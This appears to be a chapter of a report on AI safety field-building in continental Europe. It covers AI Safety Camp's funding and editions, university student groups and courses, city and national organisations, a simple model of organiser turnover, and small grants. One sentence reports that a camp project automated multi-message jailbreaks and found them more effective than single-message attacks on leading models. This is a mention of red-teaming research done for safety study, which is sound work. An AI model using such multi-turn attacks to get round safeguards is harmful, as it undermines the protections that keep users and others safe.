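The most damaging criticism came from someone who had judged an earlier application for the Long-Term Future Fund. This evaluator thought well of the camps up to 2021 but was unimpressed by almost all the research leads and topics proposed for a later edition, finding them markedly worse than in previous years, and had considered funding only the few good teams. This criticism makes the assessment a weaker guide to the current camp, because the 101 careers it covers all date from editions before research leads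 took over.

Linsefors replied that the camp accepts any project above a minimum standard, and that people in AI safety disagree widely about which projects are worth doing. She would expect any one judge to dislike most of the list. Her point is fair, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator preferred earlier lists. Chris Leong, a former participant and project lead, was grateful to the camp but wanted stricter selection, because newcomers are the least able to tell good projects from bad ones.

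Ellen and Linsefors also disagreed politically. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and supports projects that aim to stop or slow its development. Since 2024 the camp has had a separate area for these projects. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 to a later appeal but was reluctant to give much more, partly because of them. Linsefors also wants development to slow down but thinks technical solutions are still worth pursuing, and most projects were on her side of the programme.

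The appeal succeeded after Manifund agreed to extend the deadline by two weeks. It raised about $65,500, just enough to pay Linsefors and Ellen for one more edition.

### The 2025 edition

Applications rose by 65% in 2025, to 405 for 32 projects. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) describes the work of at least 27 of these projects and names about 160 people. A team of two ran a campaign called Stop AI, while a team of 23 studied how neural networks learn to predict sequences of numbers.

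The subjects were just as varied. One team created small artificial worlds with random scientific laws and asked language models to work out the laws by experiment. The leading models could do it, but not reliably. Another team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation in several layers, while one of the newer models they tested did so in a single layer and another not at all. A third automated multi-message jailbreaks and found them more effective than single-message attacks, even against the best models they tried. The Stop AI pair handed out leaflets in San Francisco several days a week for three months.

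The organisers say that the edition led to published papers, follow-up grants and moves into full-time AI safety work, but they don't give totals. A project comparing brain activity with the internal workings of GPT-2 found only small correlations, and one interpretability team described some of its experiments as inconclusive. Other teams had submitted a paper to a conference or planned to carry on. This fits the 2022 interviews, in which participants valued the experience above the results.

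The organisers raised about $103,000 in the year before their next appeal, made up of the $65,500, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If all of it went into the 2025 edition and 5–10% of 160 participants became researchers, the cost would be $6,400 to $12,900 for each of the 8 to 16 new researchers, which is at or below the bottom of the assessment's range. However, the 5–10% rate comes from smaller editions held before research leads took over, and nobody has measured it for this format.

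### The 2026 edition and after

Linsefors stopped organising after 2025, saying she was tired of running the same event but still thought the camp was great. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, took over the technical projects, and Ellen kept the ones about stopping or pausing AI.

The organisers' appeal for 2026 set out four funding levels. With $15,000, they would support ten projects without running a full programme. With $40,000, plus about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, they could pay themselves $30,500 each and run 25 projects. Another $30,000 would pay for a third organiser and allow 35 projects. With $300,000, they could also pay stipends of $1,500 to leads and $1,000 to team members across 40 projects.

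The organisers raised $45,115. The camp went ahead with 27 public projects, which was close to the plan for two organisers, and probably had little money for stipends. One project in *AI Safety Camp 11* (2025) was a new YouTube channel for short videos. Figures for participants and finished work do not appear to be public. One participant, an American official who had worked on national security, wrote that the camp was a big part of their decision to leave government for AI safety.

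That participant lived far from Europe, where the camp began. The organisers now say they aim to help people anywhere outside the Bay Area and London, and mention recruits from India. In 2025, anyone who preferred the old format could apply to stay at the Blackpool hotel during the programme, and the hotel's staff expected to accept most applicants.

In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* (2026), Ellen asked for $90,000 towards the next round, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match. The appeal needed at least $20,000 by 6 March 2026 but had no pledges in late January. The two organisers promised to examine each proposal's research assumptions more rigorously before accepting it, which is close to what Leong and the Long-Term Future Fund's evaluator had wanted.

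## Student groups at continental universities

Joining a student-run group at their university is the obvious way for students to take the first step that ML4Good expects of its applicants. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps students in the United States start such groups, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which university groups were the most common influence on their careers. Like Coefficient Giving's survey, this one covered only people who had already entered the field.

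### A year in Delft

In spring 2023 the Delft AI Safety Initiative was four months old. Jan Wehner, a master's student in computer science, ran it with four other students, and 20 to 30 people were active in it. *Humans of TU Delft*, a profile of Wehner in the university newspaper Delta, describes a group that already offered most of what older groups do.

Newcomers started with an introductory course, in which they read set texts, discussed them and did a small project. The organisers were running it for the second time. Members who wanted to go further met weekly for a "deep dive" into one topic. The group had also held two hackathons. At one, teams had to devise and build a working test of whether an AI system is safe to release. Wehner got involved because of concern about how hard it is to give AI good goals, and hoped to do safety research after graduating.

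In September 2023, student groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen hosted an online talk and question session with researchers from OpenAI. More than 1,500 people attended, according to the *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*.

The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) runs its introductory course in two versions, one for students with a technical background and one mostly for law students. Both take two to four hours of reading and two hours of discussion a week. Zurich AI Safety runs a more demanding *Paper Reading Group*, for which it recommends having some machine learning experience and having taken the local introductory course or a similar one. AI Safety Aachen's events are free and open to everyone, and the group has 47 members on Meetup.

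### How many groups there are

*In-person AI safety communities*, a directory on AISafety.com, listed 16 active or very active university groups in continental Europe on 30 March 2026. Seven were in the Netherlands (Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen, Nijmegen, Tilburg and Utrecht), three in Germany (Aachen, Saarland and Tübingen) and two in Switzerland (Lausanne and Zurich). The others were in Barcelona, Bergen, Gothenburg and Trieste.

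This count leaves out city and national groups, although some, such as AI Safety Hungary, also work with students. The directory probably misses a few groups too. For example, it has no entry for Turin, where a student has organised a group.

The directory marks groups in Munich, Würzburg, Rotterdam and Uppsala as inactive. Uppsala's first organiser no longer had time to run the group. The Munich group hosted research and coworking as well as reading, so even groups with research ambitions can fold. AI Safety Würzburg described its mission in almost the same words as the Aachen group, which the directory rates as very active. A shared template evidently makes it easy to start a group, but keeping one going still requires someone to run it every week.

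Among continental groups, only the Dutch ones appear to have published comparable figures. Their organisers supplied these totals for the coordination forum in November 2023.

| Group | Completed an introductory course | Attended hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

The figures don't include how many people started a course, so they can't be used to work out a completion rate. Still, 162 people is a respectable number for five volunteer groups and compares well with the 68 who finished AIS Collab Germany's two rounds. Delft accounted for three-quarters of hackathon attendance, which suggests that hackathons depend on a few organisers who like running them.

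### From reading group to research

The Dutch organisers discussed what held them back. They had no trouble attracting people to introductory courses, but afterwards they were short of jobs, practical work for members, and academics willing to support projects. They agreed to try three activities for course graduates by mid-2024, and to work out by the end of March how to approach established academics. After their second meeting, they realised that nobody had time to do this work and decided to just keep sharing information.

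To start research after an introductory course, a student needs a supervisor, a topic and time. Students rarely have time for an extra research project, but master's students have to write a thesis. If the thesis can be about AI safety, the university provides a supervisor and several months to work on it, and the student gets credit. So a group with access to a thesis supervisor can offer much more than one that only has a reading list.

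PhD students founded the University of Amsterdam's AI safety group. Stoop (2024) interviewed one of the founders, Leonard Bereska, for the university's news site in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*. In its first year the group grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and PhD students. Bereska asked lecturers one by one whether AI safety could be included in their courses, and was pleasantly surprised by how many were open to it. He and two colleagues taught a section on safety in a master's course on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT.

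Bereska's personal web page, *academic*, lists 19 student projects that Bereska supervised or co-supervised. The seven that began before the group launched in September 2023 were unrelated to AI safety, and six of them were about medical images. Of the 12 that began later, eight were about the inner workings of neural networks, including one on how language models represent truth, three were medical, and one was about discrimination in AI-based hiring.

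This is the clearest record of thesis and project work connected to any continental student group, but it is hard to say how much of that work the group caused. Bereska had given a talk on the alignment problem six months before the launch, so Bereska's own change of interests may have led to both the group and the new thesis topics. The list also doesn't show which students were members.

A research group that depends on one PhD student is fragile, and the mentoring programme that Bereska hoped for in 2024 seems to have stayed small. AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* offers to match students with supervisors but names only one, Leon Eshuijs, who now leads the interpretability group. It lists one piece of research, still in progress. But people do carry experience between groups. Patrik Bartak, who advises the Amsterdam group, used to help run the one in Delft, according to AI Safety Amsterdam's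 *About us*.

Among these student groups, AISIG in Groningen has done the most to organise research outside the university. In 2024–25 it planned three research groups, on interpretability, governance and privacy, and what neuroscience can contribute to alignment. Each was to meet for two hours every two weeks in a café or office, include at least one expert or experienced student, and aim for some output, from a blog post to a publication. AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups* states that the groups had no affiliation with the University of Groningen.

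AISIG also matches students with supervisors from any discipline who have at least a PhD, and helps pay for the computing power that experiments need. This money matters less at first, because much of beginners' work in interpretability uses small models. Two of Bereska's students, for example, studied models that had learned to sort numbers or play the board game Othello. Lack of money becomes an obstacle when a student wants to run many experiments on a large model, and a volunteer group without a budget can't help with that.

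### A comparison from Georgia

No continental student group appears to have published its attendance, research output and placements together. An American group in Atlanta has, and it is a fairer comparison than one in Berkeley or Boston would be, because Atlanta is not a hub for AI safety either.

The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports that the group received 359 applications for its introductory courses on technical safety and policy and accepted about 169. By the end, groups on the technical course had shrunk to about half their original size and those on the policy course to about 85%, leaving roughly 100 participants. More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs at places including MATS, METR and Anthropic.

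If all 15 had joined that year, they would be 9% of those accepted, but some must have joined earlier. The organisers call that year an outlier and say that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown interest in AI safety early on. The group therefore made less difference than its placements suggest, although the organisers describe a few people whose path changed after a single dinner or conversation.

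Georgia Tech had the same trouble after the course as the Dutch groups. The organisers suggested projects, formed teams and supervised them, but expected only two of the six projects to lead to something publishable. Both took far longer than planned, mainly because neither students nor organisers had enough time. About 40 people joined self-study groups to improve their technical skills, but only two still work with the organisers. EffiSciences' study groups in France had failed in much the same way.

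Professors made the biggest difference. *Lessons from a Year of University AI Safety Field Building*, the organisers' account of the previous year, reports that no professor had been actively interested in AI safety. The organisers then tried running projects mentored by faculty and managed by experienced students. More than 30 students responded, and six projects ran that summer. A year later, after meetings with about eight more professors, the group had verbal promises from at least six to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing had agreed to it. The group also had a free conference room.

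A group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver measured its participants' career intentions, which Georgia Tech did not. Its founders, Lucy and Josh, asked participants after the first and last sessions of their introductory course how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and found little difference. Twenty-two people answered the first time and 16 the second. Those who left were probably less interested, which would raise the average even if nobody had changed their mind, so the true effect may have been smaller still. The result surprised Josh, who had expected strong arguments to be enough to persuade students because they often put little thought into their choice of career.

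About seven former participants in the Vancouver group now work in AI safety, and the founders guess that the group influenced some of their decisions. Given the survey, continental organisers have reason to be careful about counting people who complete a course as recruits.

### Support for organisers

Kairos, the American non-profit to which ENAIS refers student organisers, is the main source of help. In July 2025 it took over most of Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety student groups. Open Philanthropy said it still considered the work extremely valuable but wanted to hand over its small grant programmes where it could.

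Kairos combined that funding with its own mentoring scheme to create the Pathfinder Fellowship. Organisers have regular calls with a mentor who has run a group before, and get access to workshops and a library of guides (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). Each group receives $500 to start with and then a budget that the organiser and mentor draw up together. The fellowship may also pay some graduate students for their time, but not undergraduates.

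Dinner at the Vancouver group's weekly sessions cost 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head. At that price, the $500 would feed a course of 32 people about twice, so budgets for the rest of the year matter more. Groups that aren't legal entities spend the money with a capped payment card from a partner organisation in Berkeley, so a student in Delft or Trieste doesn't need to register an association first. Experienced organisers can apply for funding without mentoring at any time of year.

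Any university group in the world can apply to Pathfinder, but it is unclear how many in Europe have done so. Kairos says that Pathfinder's predecessor, a mentoring scheme, supported organisers at more than 35 universities, but does not break them down by country. Of the six organisers praising Pathfinder on its website, two were in England and one was on the continent, in Turin. The Turin organiser valued the advice on a career in AI safety as well as the help with the group.

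Efforts to start new groups have been concentrated in the United States. Kairos funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for capable students at universities without a group, persuades them to found one and can take on some of the early organising. All 36 universities on its priority list are American. The organisers said they started there because of their limited capacity, their knowledge of American universities and the country's influence. They said they were moving towards working globally and would pass on contacts elsewhere in the meantime.

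European groups get more practical help from AI Safety Collab, and some have contributed to the shared materials. According to CeSIA, the group at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg taught from early drafts of the *AI Safety Atlas*, first over 12 weeks and then over eight. Neither Kairos nor AI Safety Collab can provide the local thesis supervisors that the Dutch groups lacked.

### Courses that count towards a degree

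The people behind EffiSciences taught AI safety as part of a degree. Their Turing Seminar runs in the MVA master's at ENS Paris-Saclay, one of France's most prestigious AI degrees, and they also taught it at ENS Ulm in Paris. Both schools are among the most selective in the country.

The early version of the course had ten two-hour sessions, starting with what the latest AI systems could do, then covering how they might cause a catastrophe, and ending with interpretability. Dana and colleagues stressed that even an academic course needs discussion, and the teachers sometimes paused for ten minutes so that students could debate. A later version has seven sessions and a project. The teachers also proposed a final exam on AI safety for other researchers' courses, which would reach students who had not chosen the subject.

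Offering academic credit changes which students attend. A student who joins an evening reading group is already curious about AI safety, while one who needs credits may simply prefer the Turing Seminar to another option. Students who come for credit are less likely to go into the field, but also less likely to have found it without the seminar. In the first year, at most 18% of the seminar's students sought further training or planned to teach it, compared with the 44% of bootcamp participants who became highly involved.

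Dana and colleagues admitted that the seminar had not been an efficient way to draw people in, partly because of the shortage of AI safety internships in France. The Dutch volunteers had run into the same shortage. The French teachers kept the course partly because it gave them credibility and contacts at the universities and showed that interpretability was mature enough to teach. They advised others to find someone who can teach and then send a couple of emails, since a university may say yes more readily than organisers expect.

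Running a programme as a university course also spares volunteers some tiring work. Organisers in Vancouver never registered as an official club and struggled all year to find rooms, whereas a university course has a room and a weekly slot. Students who drop out of a course also lose their credits, which gives them a stronger reason to keep coming than a certificate from a volunteer group. The Turing Seminar's teachers do not appear to have published attendance figures, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

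Whether a course continues depends largely on who pays the teacher. The Turing Seminar continued after moving from EffiSciences to CeSIA, which lists two later editions among its past courses. But the seminar's main teacher was Segerie, who now directs CeSIA, and CeSIA depends on grants. If the grants ended, the universities would still have a slot for the course but might have nobody to teach it.

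Elsewhere, university staff have started courses, which don't depend on grants in the same way. The University of Tartu in Estonia ran a seminar in autumn 2023 that ended with a four-week project. Its *Special Course in Machine Learning* met entirely over Zoom. In the winter of 2025–26, a professor and a colleague taught the University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and Saarland University offered *LLM safety (UdS, Winter 25-26)* (2025), on language models and attacks against them.

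These courses reach fewer people than one might expect, and they don't always teach what a student group would. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* had 20 places and covered bias, privacy, the robustness and verification of AI systems, and the explanation of their results. Someone who came to the field because they were worried about catastrophe might find little about it there. Teachers who can choose their material often choose what their department already studies. A student group can cover what the courses leave out, and Aachen has one.

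Tübingen has the most complete set of options. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety*, a lecture course with exercises in summer 2026, was worth six credit points, which usually means 150 to 180 hours of work. Over 14 weeks that is 11 to 13 hours a week, more than twice what AISIG asks of its participants. One of the three teachers, Maksym Andriushchenko, also belongs to the AI Safety and Alignment group at ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a few minutes' walk away, so a student who did well could ask about a research project there. The city's student group runs talks and a reading group for people who have not yet decided whether to commit that much time.

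## City and national groups, and what happens when their organisers leave

City and national groups recruit people with jobs as well as students, so their organisers don't have to leave at graduation. Many leave anyway, and most groups are too new to show whether they can survive their departure. The five groups below launched between 2023 and 2026.

| Group | Started | Paid posts | Money | Handovers | Latest evidence |
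|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest AI Safety, now AI Safety Hungary | February 2023, after a pilot in autumn 2022 | Five people sharing about 86 hours a week in autumn 2024 | Open Philanthropy, for group costs | Founder to a colleague by January 2026 | Hiring for operations in January 2026 |
| AI Safety Berlin | February 2025 | None at launch | None at launch | None known | Large public events in 2026 |
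| Dutch Network for AI Safety; Safe AI Netherlands | By October 2025; by 2026 | None known | None known | A Groningen student group became the first chapter of Safe AI Netherlands | Chapters in three cities in 2026 |
| Brussels AGI Collective | Call for founders in 2024 | None known | BlueDot supports its events | New name by April 2026 | Two events in June 2026 |
| Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) | January 2026 | Founder full-time from the start, a second full-time person after six months; pay unclear | Its founder, donors on Manifund, two sponsors for one event | None | Active in autumn 2026 |

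### Budapest

Gergő Gáspár, who later directed ENAIS, started in autumn 2022 with about ten people from Budapest's effective altruism community, and led their introductory course while taking it for the first time. Budapest AI Safety launched in February 2023 with an intensive one-week course, which 22 people applied for. The team was overstretched, so Gáspár postponed the second half, and most participants did not return for it. Thirteen people applied for a weekly course that spring, and seven finished it. About 45 people signed up for a hackathon on AI governance, and 18 came.

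After six months, Gáspár thought the goals had been too ambitious and that straining the team had probably reduced what the group could do in the long run. But Gáspár, partly for lack of a technical background, had also hired people part-time to lead the technical and policy courses, so the teaching did not depend on the founder.

In early 2024 the group opened its courses to the whole country and became AI Safety Hungary. *Growing together*, a joint review of 2024 by EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary, reports that the staff grew from four people working a combined 70 hours a week at the start of the year to five working about 86 hours by the autumn. Four of the five also ran EA Hungary, the national effective altruism group, which together took them another 45 hours a week.

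More staff and paid social media adverts brought in many more applicants, but the number of graduates hardly rose. In autumn 2023, 38 people applied for the introductory course and 16 finished. The three rounds in 2024 had 72, 132 and 136 applicants, of whom 17, 22 and 14 finished. Discussion leaders considered 23 of the participants who came through the adverts promising, so the adverts may have improved the quality of the intake.

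By January 2026 Gáspár had left and Milán Alexy was running AI Safety Hungary. Alexy had worked alongside Gáspár for at least two years and had managed volunteers with Lili Csabai. Gáspár and Csabai both stayed on as advisers. The group was then looking for an operations lead to run the courses, the newsletter and the database of participants. It offered $12 to $26 an hour for 15 to 30 hours a week. After a two-month trial, the contract would run for about five months, with renewal depending on performance and funding.

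The Hungarian team had less success with volunteers. Two students at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics ran an effective altruism course for eight people in autumn 2023, and their group then became inactive. An intern did great work on AI Safety Hungary's social media in spring 2024, but the team had no system for continuing it and posted little after the intern stopped.

The team also helped ENAIS start AI Safety Dublin and ran a joint course with it. AI Safety Bulgaria grew in the opposite order from Budapest. A few volunteers began with online courses for the whole country in 2024, then started building an in-person network in Sofia in 2025.

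### Berlin and Brussels

The organisers of AI Safety Berlin announced their group in February 2025, when they were open to funding but not looking for it. That year they worked with BlueDot Impact on its *AI Futures Forum*, for which 62 people registered. In 2026 they joined a student group at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, to host two co-authors of Europe 2031, a scenario in which Europe becomes economically and politically marginal. The event page, AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right*, lists 206 attendees. That may be a count of registrations, which can differ greatly from attendance, as at the Budapest hackathon. However, the organisers were expecting about 200 people.

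Berlin keeps its costs low. For AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*, the Hertie School provided the venue, and the organisers arranged free desks for the day and asked people to buy their own lunch for about €10. The Hertie invitation came from "Manuel", presumably Manuel Allgaier, who co-directed ENAIS in 2024 and had previously directed EA Germany. If so, Berlin had an unpaid organiser with years of professional experience, which few cities can count on.

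In Brussels, ENAIS wanted a paid organiser from the start. The 2024 call for founders, *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, named two local people who would help: Tom Dugnoille, a software engineer who organised the city's effective altruism group, and Armand Bosquillon de Jenlis, an independent AI policy researcher. The founders were to run courses for hundreds of professionals a year and help students start university groups.

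In December 2024, ENAIS's *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* listed a salary of €80,000 to €120,000 before tax, if ENAIS could find the money. ENAIS expected the director to keep about €42,000 to €62,000 after tax. At the hourly rates AI Safety Hungary offered for its operations lead, its whole team, which works 86 hours a week in total, would cost about $54,000 to $116,000 a year, roughly as much as the Brussels director alone.

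No paid director seems to have been appointed. Dugnoille co-hosted a café meet-up with BlueDot Impact under the name AI Safety Brussels. On 10 December 2025, 62 people attended BlueDot's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, on whether EU rules can influence how companies build AI elsewhere. By April 2026 Dugnoille and David Timis were running events as the Brussels AGI Collective, and 82 people came to their *Solving Europe's AI talent equation*. Two more evenings followed in June, on policies for an uncertain future and on the Europe 2031 scenario.

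BlueDot presented the December event, but the Brussels collective organised the one on 2 June with BlueDot's support. Whoever runs an event page usually has the guest list, so the collective could now write to its audience directly. Its new name drops the word "safety", which may make it easier to attract people from policy jobs.

The collective holds talks followed by drinks, but it does not appear to run the courses that ENAIS had in mind. Volunteers with jobs can organise a talk every month or two, but they would struggle to teach hundreds of professionals a year.

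### The Netherlands

The Dutch organisers had realised in 2023 that none of them had time for joint projects, so seven people signed a notice seeking a paid national director. They included Gáspár, the co-director of EA Netherlands, and the founders of the groups in Eindhoven, Tilburg and Rotterdam. ENAIS hoped to offer €45,000 to €78,000 a year for full-time work.

The Dutch Network for AI Safety launched at the *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, which it hosted with BlueDot Impact and EA Netherlands. The event page shows 37 people registered. It is unclear whether the network ever got the salary ENAIS was trying to raise.

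A second national body, Safe AI Netherlands, grew out of a student group. Alexander Müller began pressing for a national organisation while co-director of AISIG in Groningen, and by 2026 was directing the new body, which had chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. Müller's personal page, *Alexander Müller*, lists its work as at least nine rounds of an introductory course, more than 100 students and a research hub with four supervisors. The organisation has also worked with the municipality of Westerkwartier on rules for AI use.

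Müller was still a master's student, so the new national body has the same weakness as the student groups it coordinates. It works with the Dutch Network for AI Safety, but it is unclear which of the two would step in if a chapter lost its organisers.

### Germany

Evander Hammer, who had worked on ML4Good's German bootcamps and AI Safety Collab, said German organisers had discussed a central organisation many times over the years. Jessica Pu Wang started one, Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), in January 2026, about a month after a first call with Gáspár. Wang, who had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, paid for SAIGE with her own money.

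SAIGE's main programme is a three-month online research incubator. Manon Kempermann, the founder of AI Safety Saarland, had run something similar there and led the national version as a volunteer. SAIGE accepted 22 of the 69 people who applied to mentor a project, because it could not handle more. Nearly 300 people registered for the launch event. That is a lot of interest for an organisation a few months old, but SAIGE will need a stricter measure of the results, because it counts unpaid work such as giving an educational talk as a successful outcome, as well as a permanent job at a safety organisation.

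SAIGE's appeal on Manifund drew support from many organisers, several of whom knew Wang personally. Jonathan Mannhart, a local organiser, described a gap between running a reading group and putting a member in touch with the people who could change their career. Martin Milbradt, who organises in Berlin, thought a national AI safety day would be hard to hold without an organisation behind it.

Wang soon planned a larger event than a national day, the 2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day, at which SAIGE expected around 230 people. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, agreed to co-host. SAIGE had already held its first in-person session at Foresight's Berlin premises, where *Talent Needs in AI Safety* drew 85 people. The plan for the day included talks, workshops, a showcase of incubator projects and a panel on government AI security institutes. Germany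 had announced its own institute on 9 June. BlueDot and the Global Technology Risk Foundation supported the event, and Wang looked for more money for the venue and catering.

Wang was hiring someone to help with operations, but kept responsibility for strategy, choosing the venue and speakers, partnerships and fundraising. In the Manifund appeal she had named her own burnout as a main risk, because the project could lose momentum before it could run without her. She proposed paying four other people to reduce that risk. Johannes Koch joined her after she had spent six months as the only full-time member of staff.

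### What a group loses with its organiser

Organisers leave because they finish their studies, burn out or get a better job. Kempermann, for example, was writing a thesis while leading SAIGE's incubator, and Gáspár left ENAIS for a job at EA UK. Such a move may be good for the field, even though the network loses an experienced organiser.

A new organiser has to work out what the last one knew. In a small group, one person often has the password to the mailing list, knows which lecturer will book a room, and is the only one a funder has ever spoken to. AI Safety Hungary's newsletter went to 140 people in October 2023 and to 530 in December 2024. Without that list, a successor would have to start again with adverts to fill a course.

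Web pages are a poor guide to whether a group is still active. The inactive group in Würzburg, for example, has a mission statement online. Web pages can also make an active group look neglected. The effective altruism movement's main forum still lists the Hungarian organisation as Budapest AI Safety Group, a version of the name it gave up in early 2024. A student looking for a group should check the date of its last event and whether a named person is hosting the next one.

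### A simple model of turnover

Suppose a group has three organisers, and each independently has a 50% chance of leaving in a given year, a reasonable rate for students on a two-year master's. Suppose also that if anyone stays, they recruit replacements before the next year begins. The group then collapses only if all three leave in the same year, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Its chance of collapsing within four years is 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 41%.

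| Organisers | Chance that all leave in one year | Chance that this happens within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94% |
| 2 | 25% | 68% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |

Recruiting replacements makes a big difference. Without them, there would be an 82% chance that all three original organisers had left after four years.

In its 2025 search for a Dutch national director, ENAIS named nine local groups. By March 2026, AISafety.com's directory of university groups listed seven of them as active. It marked Rotterdam as inactive and did not list Maastricht as active. Losing two of nine groups (22%) in at most 15 months would be close to the model's figure for groups of two. But nine groups are too few to test the model, and Maastricht may be missing from the directory.

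In practice, organisers' departures are linked. Friends who start a group together are often in the same year of the same degree and graduate together. When one of three organisers leaves, the other two have more work and are more likely to burn out. If one grant pays all the organisers, they may all have to stop when it ends. In Hungary, the same four people ran both the effective altruism group and the AI safety group, so one resignation could damage both.

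Suppose that in one year out of five something makes everyone leave at once, and that in other years each organiser leaves independently with probability 37.5%. Each organiser still has a 50% chance of leaving in any year, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. But a group of three now has a 24% chance of losing everyone in a given year and a 67% chance within four years, about the same as a group of two in the first model. Adding more organisers hardly helps, and even a group of ten would have a 59% chance of collapse within four years, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the years when everyone leaves at once.

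One organiser's departure can also make another's less likely, since a conscientious organiser may stay an extra year because a colleague is leaving. That would make the group more likely to survive than the model predicts, at least until the person who stayed burns out.

The model also assumes that any remaining organiser is enough to keep a group going, although those who remain may not have access to its accounts. If only one of three organisers has the mailing list password and never shares it, the group has a 94% chance of losing access within four years, the same as a group with one organiser.

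### Which remedies have worked

The best evidence for overlapping terms comes from Hungary, where Alexy had worked with the founder for at least two years before taking over. EA Netherlands, an effective altruism group with paid staff, gets the same benefit from having two co-directors. When Marieke de Visscher decided to leave after more than seven years in the organisation, the other co-director was still there to hire and train a successor. Student groups can easily do something similar by recruiting a first-year as one of the organisers. However, the Hungarian group also had several paid staff, so we cannot tell from this one case how much the overlap helped.

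Written handovers are harder to find in these cases. The closest is AI Safety Hungary's job advert, which describes the systems the operations lead will look after. Wang kept a diary of SAIGE's early decisions and showed it to Kazuki Kimura, who runs a group in Tokyo that has existed for a few years but has struggled to grow. A document like that can help a newcomer avoid some mistakes, but it does not give them a funder's trust. Sharing passwords among three people takes a few minutes, and in the first model it cuts the four-year risk of losing them from 94% to 41%.

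A legal entity gives a group its own bank account and lets it sign contracts, so it can keep a grant after the person who applied for it leaves. SAIGE planned to register as an association once it had the money. Volunteers in Poland found it easier to start under an existing organisation. According to AI Safety Poland (2026), their group is formally a project of EA Poland, which acts as its fiscal sponsor by receiving and managing its money. The arrangement works well, but the volunteers plan to register their own entity, partly because the link with effective altruism may confuse outsiders and partly because charities get free software and other benefits. A registered group still needs people to organise meetings, though, and an association with no active members can stay on the register for years.

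Paying one organiser helps if it makes that person less likely to leave. If one of three organisers leaves with probability 20% instead of 50%, the risk of losing everyone falls from 12.5% to 5% a year, and from 41% to 19% over four years. But this assumes that the money continues, and the Hungarian operations post was secure for about seven months at most. If the same grant pays several people, its end affects them all at once, which makes a larger team little safer than a small one. Gáspár also left Budapest despite being paid, though by then the group had other paid staff who could take over.

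The organisers in Poland tried a fixed term instead. They were unpaid, but in 2026 Jakub Nowak agreed to be half-time executive director until the end of September, with the option of going full-time if funding allowed. With a fixed date, the other volunteers at least know when they need to have a successor or a salary ready.

In countries with many student groups, the main reason to want a national body is that it can restart inactive groups, but none of the five cases yet includes a successful restart. SAIGE began by supporting new groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. Its earlier list had Kassel instead of Nuremberg, and neither list included Munich or Würzburg, where groups had gone inactive. In Hungary, a national team with paid staff could not keep the student group at the technical university going. Restarting a group still requires someone in that city who wants to run it.

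National bodies also recruit from the groups they are meant to protect. Kempermann came to SAIGE from the Saarland group, and Müller came to Safe AI Netherlands from the Groningen group. If this leaves them less time for their own groups, SAIGE, for example, may help the Frankfurt group while weakening the one in Saarland.

Gáspár connects nearly all of these cases: Gáspár founded the Hungarian group, led the searches for directors in Brussels and the Netherlands, and advised Wang from the beginning. Experience gained in Budapest was therefore available in Germany, even after Gáspár had moved to London. Several young groups have also relied on Gáspár for advice and introductions.

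### Small grants in 2026

AI Safety Camp had already felt the effects of a small-grant funder's refusal. The Hungarian review acknowledges support in 2024 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the EA Infrastructure Fund (which helped with salaries) and Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy handed its student-group funding to Kairos a year later, city and national groups benefited little. Nico Hillbrand, an organiser in Aachen, welcomed SAIGE partly because it offered support beyond what Kairos and the effective altruism network provided.

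In 2026 BlueDot became an important source of small grants. It gave AI Safety Poland $4,800, mostly for the costs of five local meet-ups, and approved the grant in less than two hours. This speed is valuable because an organiser who waits months for a decision may lose the venue. But the grant came to only about $960 per event. Spent on wages at $16 an hour, it would have paid for 300 hours, or ten to twenty weeks of the Hungarian operations lead's time.

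SAIGE had more trouble raising enough for salaries. Its Manifund appeal originally had a $50,000 minimum, which Manifund lowered to $5,000 at Wang's request. The Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* shows that Wang also received a fellowship for her work on SAIGE but doesn't give the amount.

None of the five groups seems to have closed in 2026 because a funder withdrew, but groups announce grants more readily than refusals, and a group that never started would leave no record. Funding has more clearly affected what groups do. Money for an evening event was easier to get than money for an organiser, and Berlin, Brussels and the Polish cities all held many events. BlueDot has also co-hosted or funded activities in Amsterdam, Berlin, Brussels and Poland, and SAIGE's European day. If it changed its priorities, all of these groups could lose support in the same year.

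## Summer fellowships and residencies on the continent

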